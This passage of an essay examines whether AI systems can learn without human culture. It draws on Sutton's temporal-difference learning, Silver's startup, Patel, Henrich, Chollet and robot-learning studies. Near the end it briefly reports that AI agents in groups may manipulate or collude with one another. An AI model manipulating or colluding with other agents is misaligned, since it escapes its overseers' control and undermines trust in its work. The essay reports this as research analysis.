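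The claim is partly about researchers' habits, and the record is too mixed to justify "always." Go fits the claim well, but in StarCraft, AlphaStar made almost no progress without human games and played best when its training kept it close to human play.

Sutton also has an answer to the problem of rewards that come too late. Patel asked how a program could learn something like founding a company, where the payoff might take ten years. Sutton pointed to temporal-difference learning, a method he helped to invent. The learner keeps a forecast, *V*, of how well things will turn out from each situation. After every action, it compares the new forecast with the old one:

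surprise = reward + *V*(situation after) − *V*(situation before).

(The full rule also gives later rewards slightly less weight.) Suppose a chess program forecasts a 50 per cent chance of winning, captures a piece, and raises the forecast to 65 per cent. The surprise is +0.15, and the program strengthens the move without waiting for the end of the game. It also raises its forecast for the earlier position. Real results correct the forecasts for the last moves of a game, and those forecasts correct the ones before them, so the learner gradually produces its own feedback during the game.

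How much this helps depends on the task. With a combination lock, the learner has no success to work back from until it first opens the lock, so no situation looks more promising than another. With manioc, the forecast would move the wrong way, so the method would strengthen a careless cook's mistake for years. Sutton adds that a learner can learn from everything it observes, not only from reward. That would teach a hunter a good deal about seals, but Wills, who observed himself closely for weeks, had no way to see an enzyme.

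Sutton argues that every child has to learn about the world from the beginning, whereas people could copy a trained program and use it as the starting point for the next. He thinks avoiding this relearning would be much more important than learning from people. In Mesoudi's model, culture stalls when each generation spends nearly all its effort learning what the last one knew. Copying a file takes almost no effort, so a line of programs need not stall for that reason.

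In April 2025, Sutton and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, published an essay called *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that in mathematics, programming and science, models have already learned most of what they can from human data, and that the most valuable discoveries are beyond what people already know. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that people had written over many years, then generated about a hundred million more by practising with software that checks each proof.

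They also point out that an imitator inherits its teachers' mistakes. A model trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and could have corrected this only by testing predictions. This is a good argument against relying on imitation alone. But the people who replaced spirits with Newtonian physics read their predecessors as well as testing their ideas against the world, so the example doesn't show that experience would have been enough. AlphaProof also started with human proofs, though they soon made up only a thousandth of its examples.

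### What David Silver's company has promised

Silver left DeepMind and started a London company, Ineffable Intelligence. He wants it to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. Huang and Lin describe the plan in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written for Sequoia, an investment firm backing him. The program will have no pretraining and won't imitate anyone. It will learn everything from the consequences of its own actions, starting with basic movements, and Huang and Lin think it could rediscover language, science, mathematics and technology.

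No one has made a stronger claim for learning without culture, because this program would have to reinvent most of what people have ever worked out, far more than a castaway needs to get through a winter.

Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, and that Google Cloud will supply computing power. Neither Kahn nor Huang and Lin, who describe the company's plan, mention any results from its programs. The investment shows that Silver and his backers believe in the method, but it isn't evidence that the method works. Three of the new recruits worked with Silver on AlphaStar, so they know how badly that program did without human games.

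### The case that a learner needs a culture to start from

Patel argued in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (October 2025) that Sutton had drawn too sharp a line between imitation and experience. A language model in training guesses the next word, sees the real one and adjusts, which is a very short trial. This teaches the model about people's words and not directly about the world, but it can make the model capable enough to learn from the results of its own attempts. Models trained first on human text and then through practice have reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Patel says nobody could have trained a model to do this from scratch, because it would never have stumbled on a right answer.

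He borrows the comparison of human text to fossil fuel from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. An economy could not have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels. It needed a cheap fuel in between, even though that fuel would run out.

Patel concedes that somebody will probably build a learner that starts from nothing and outperforms every earlier system trained on human data. He and Sutton therefore mostly agree about what experience can eventually do, but disagree about whether the first very capable programs will need to learn from human records. Patel's claim about the Olympiad is also a judgement, since he cites no attempt to do it from scratch. Somebody might manage it by starting with very easy theorems, much as DreamerV3 reached its diamonds through a series of small rewards.

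Henrich's position on machines is milder than his work on explorers might suggest. He told Patel that human brains are not very good at solving problems, "otherwise the lost European explorers could survive". But when Patel suggested that AIs could copy everything they know directly to one another, Henrich saw great potential for enlarging what he calls the collective brain, the pooled knowledge of a connected population. He did not claim that machines could never manage without human culture, and said he had no strong opinions on the subject.

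He worried that machines might lose the accidents that drive invention. Many innovations began as copying mistakes, and others came from chance meetings. He cited a study of Silicon Valley which found that companies refer to each other's patents more often when their employees go to the same coffee shops. Wars, epidemics and bad weather also force people to try new things, and a population of identical programs might face too few such disruptions.

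François Chollet, the AI researcher who later devised the ARC puzzles, made a more general argument in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), which disputes the idea that one sufficiently clever machine could quickly redesign itself into something far cleverer. In his view, a person's ability to solve problems depends only partly on the brain. Most of a modern person's ability lies outside the head, in books, tools and institutions. A gifted child born ten thousand years ago would have learned one language with a few thousand words and never learned to read. No human brain has ever designed something more intelligent than itself, and Chollet concluded that if anything does so, it will be a civilisation.

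Chollet supported this with the case of children who grew up in the wild and could not learn human language or behaviour when they returned. These cases are weak evidence about what culture contributes, because they are poorly documented and neglect may have damaged the children. Chollet's main argument, like the argument from explorers, infers that no individual could do something from the fact that none has. The inference also may not hold for a program, which could keep learning for longer than a human lifetime.

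In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a learner acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. By this definition, a program that plays millions of games can become unbeatable without being very intelligent, because its skill comes from extensive practice. Chollet can therefore accept everything that AlphaZero achieved. Experience can replace culture in any task that a learner can repeat often enough, but the learner will still do badly in a situation it meets only once.

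The ARC puzzles that came with this definition are hard to reconcile with the 2017 essay. Chollet designed them to need only knowledge that children have early in life, such as counting, simple geometry and the idea of an object, and to avoid language and facts that people learn from their culture. This design makes sense only if a large part of intelligence can be measured apart from culture. If it can, a clever individual brings something to a new problem that did not come from civilisation, as defenders of the cognitive niche argue.

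### Speeding up trials in the physical world

Silver and Sutton accept that physical experience takes time. A new drug needs real trials, for example, and they suggest that such delays may naturally limit how fast a program can improve.

Robots gather experience slowly. In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping*, Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016) had between six and fourteen robot arms practise picking up objects for two months, which produced about 800,000 attempts. At that rate, the arms would have needed about a year to make as many grasps as AlphaGo Zero played games in three days. Grasping is also easy to practise, since each attempt lasts a few seconds and the robot can detect almost immediately whether it is holding something.

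Researchers have since found ways for machines to learn from far fewer trials. In *DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022), a four-legged robot learned in one hour to roll off its back, stand up and walk, with no simulator and no human examples. It built a model of how its body responded and did much of its practice there, as DreamerV3 later did in Minecraft. The researchers rewarded it in stages, first for being upright, then for standing, then for moving forward, and a baby giraffe presumably gets something similar from its genes.

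Robots still need people's help to learn work that requires precision. Luo, Xu and colleagues published *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* in 2025. Their robot arms learned jobs such as fitting parts to a computer's motherboard, mostly in one to two and a half hours of real practice, and then succeeded almost every time. If an attempt takes ten to twenty seconds, that is hundreds of attempts. But the training looked a lot like an apprenticeship. The researchers first gave the robot a few dozen demonstrations, and a person took over to correct it when it went wrong. Without either kind of help, the method failed.

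Laboratories can run many trials side by side. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that the language model GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 chemical mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. An automated laboratory tested them, and the model used the results to plan each new round. The companies say the best mixture cut the cost of the protein by about 40 per cent. That is a large number of trials for physical experiments, but far fewer than the millions of games that game-playing programs play, and the model had already been trained on a great deal of biology.

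Adding robots allows more trials at once, but each trial still takes a season. Suppose the ten-step root recipe gave a clear signal about every step, but only once a year. Five robots could test the five options for one step each year and finish in ten years. Twenty-five robots could test every combination of options for two steps each year and finish in five years, and 3,125 could test five steps at a time and finish in two. Each year saved therefore takes many more robots than the last.

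Some trials also use up what the learner is studying. A thousand robots practising hunting at seals' breathing holes would collect a thousand days of experience every day, but only until they had killed or frightened off the seals.

### Whether the learner survives its mistakes

What a program learns can survive the loss of the robot it controls. If a robot falls through thin ice after sending home a record of what the ice looked like, its designers lose an expensive machine but gain a useful warning, whereas the lesson is lost when a hunter falls through alone. A trial-and-error search that would probably kill a lone cook might destroy only a few of a company's robots.

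Robots are too expensive to let them break freely while they learn. DayDreamer filtered the commands sent to its robot's motors, because a beginner's jerky movements can damage them. Such precautions prevent some of the learner's errors, but somebody has to know beforehand which errors to prevent.

Many mistakes harm people other than the learner. A program learning to prescribe drugs could make any number of fatal mistakes on simulated patients, but a hospital could not let it learn by killing real ones, even though the program would survive. Human societies gained much of their medical and dietary know-how through such deaths, over centuries and without anyone intending to run an experiment.

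A learning program can also lose what it knows without any accident to its body. Sutton told Patel that training a network on something new often interferes catastrophically with what it learned before. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, about Oak Lab, a company Sutton has founded with a former student, reports that he now considers this forgetting "totally curable". Until someone demonstrates a cure in a large system, the usual protection is to restore a copy saved before the damage, which works only if somebody notices the damage. If the harm appears as slowly as manioc poisoning, the designers may have to discard years of later learning along with it, or may never find out which saved copy was the last sound one.

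### Human knowledge inside the simulator

Practising in a simulator is the easiest way to avoid slow and dangerous trials. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI trained a program on about 13,000 years of simulated practice, then used it to control a real robot hand. The simulator did not match reality exactly, so OpenAI kept varying the size of the cube, the friction and other properties until the program could cope with almost any of these variations. The real hand solved the cube in 60 per cent of attempts that needed fifteen turns, and in 20 per cent of the hardest ones. Ordinary software chose the turns, so the program had learned only how to handle the cube.

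OpenAI's method shows that a simulator can be wrong in many details and still be useful, as long as reality falls within the range of its variations. People choose that range and can include only what they have thought of.

If Wills had been able to write a computer simulator of Cooper Creek in 1861, he would have included the cold, the crows, the fish and the hard work of pounding nardoo, which he would have treated as a starchy food that fills the stomach. A program that practised in it for a million years would have learned to live on nardoo. If he had varied the food's properties at random, as OpenAI varied friction, he might have covered foods that nourish badly or taste bitter, but he would hardly have thought of a food that destroys a vitamin.

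A simulator that worked from the basic laws of physics and chemistry would include the enzyme even if its programmer had never heard of it. But nobody can simulate a whole human body that way. People also worked out those laws over centuries, so the simulator would replace one body of cultural know-how with another, as Nansen's rifles did.

In some fields, a learning program needs very little human knowledge. The rules of Go fit on a page, and software for checking proofs needs only the rules of logic. Simulators in these fields are exact because the rules define the whole task, and programs that learn from experience have had their best results there. Sutton himself told Patel that mathematics is different from the empirical world, where a learner has to find out what the consequences are.

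Sutton and Silver may also disagree about where experience should come from. Sutton's "big world hypothesis" holds that the world is far more complex than any learner or simulator, so a learner has to keep adjusting to the part it encounters. He and his co-founder at Oak Lab call synthetic data "a big mistake". Huang and Lin write that the program built by Silver's company, Ineffable, will learn "in a world built to teach it". If that world is a simulator, its builders will in a sense be teaching the program, whether or not it imitates anyone.

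Ordinary training environments contain a lot of human guidance. According to IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore*, researchers design the environments, set the tasks, write the programs that check the answers, and decide what counts as success. Li's company, Induction Labs, tries to reduce this guidance by letting a model explore a computer terminal without set tasks. By the company's own count, the model reached up to five times as many different situations as a program with a fixed way of exploring. But a terminal is an odd place to study learning without culture, since people invented every command in it.

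A learner can avoid borrowed knowledge by building its own simulator from what it observes, as the walking robot did. But that simulator contains only what the learner's real trials have shown. This was enough for learning to walk, because the robot could detect every stumble at once. Eating nardoo gave no such immediate feedback, so a simulator built from Wills's trials would have been no better than his own theory.

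### One learner or a population

Boyd and colleagues claim that no single individual could invent the know-how a culture accumulates. Whether a program that runs thousands of copies of itself is a single individual depends on how the copies share what they learn.

Suppose that 1,000 copies of a network start with the same settings, *θ*, and each plays one game. From its own game, copy *i* works out an adjustment *g*ᵢ that would improve its play. The program then averages the adjustments and gives every copy the same new settings:

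new *θ* = *θ* + *η* × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*₁₀₀₀)/1000,

where *η* controls the size of the change. One network that played all 1,000 games itself before adjusting would get exactly the same result. Copies that share in this way are one learner doing many things at once, and nothing gets lost between them because they never have to teach one another. Robot arms that feed all their attempts to one network are likewise a single learner with several bodies.

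When copies of a network go on learning separately, their settings diverge, and the average of two networks that have solved a problem in different ways may not solve it at all. The copies then need another way to pass on what they have learned, such as showing, explaining or writing things down. AlphaStar's league of different opponents and Cook and colleagues' generations were both populations of separate learners.

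Henrich's model of Tasmania explains why he worries about copies that are too exact. In the model, a skill improves only when some learners copy it inexactly and happen to surpass their master. If everyone copied perfectly, the skill would neither decline nor improve, however many learners there were. Likewise, a million identical programs would discover nothing until they began to try different things. Programs can do that deliberately by adding random moves, as AlphaGo Zero did, and Henrich agreed with Patel that keeping many different variants could solve the problem.

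Larger populations also have drawbacks. *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian article about an essay by Tim Genewein of DeepMind, says that experiments with groups of AI agents have improved results on some tasks, but that coordination wastes more effort as the groups grow. Errors can also spread from one agent to another, and agents may manipulate one another or collude. Students in the totem-pole game similarly wasted effort when they watched each other instead of searching.

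If a program that pools experience from many simultaneous games counts as one learner, AlphaGo Zero is a clear case of an individual outdoing a culture. Chollet could reply that a learner with perfect records, thousands of bodies and no fixed lifespan is more like a civilisation than a brain. Both descriptions are fair, but a sailor stranded on King William Island could not learn as the program does, because he has one body and cannot average what he learns from his mistakes with what others learn from theirs.

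Sutton raised a version of this question himself. An AI with spare computing power could use it to become more capable, or it could send a copy of itself to study something on the other side of the planet and report back. He didn't know which would be better. He worried that what the copy had learned might contain something like a virus. If you built that into your own thinking, he said, you could "lose your mind this way". A program would need to judge which of its returning copies to trust, and people have the same difficulty when they choose whom to imitate.
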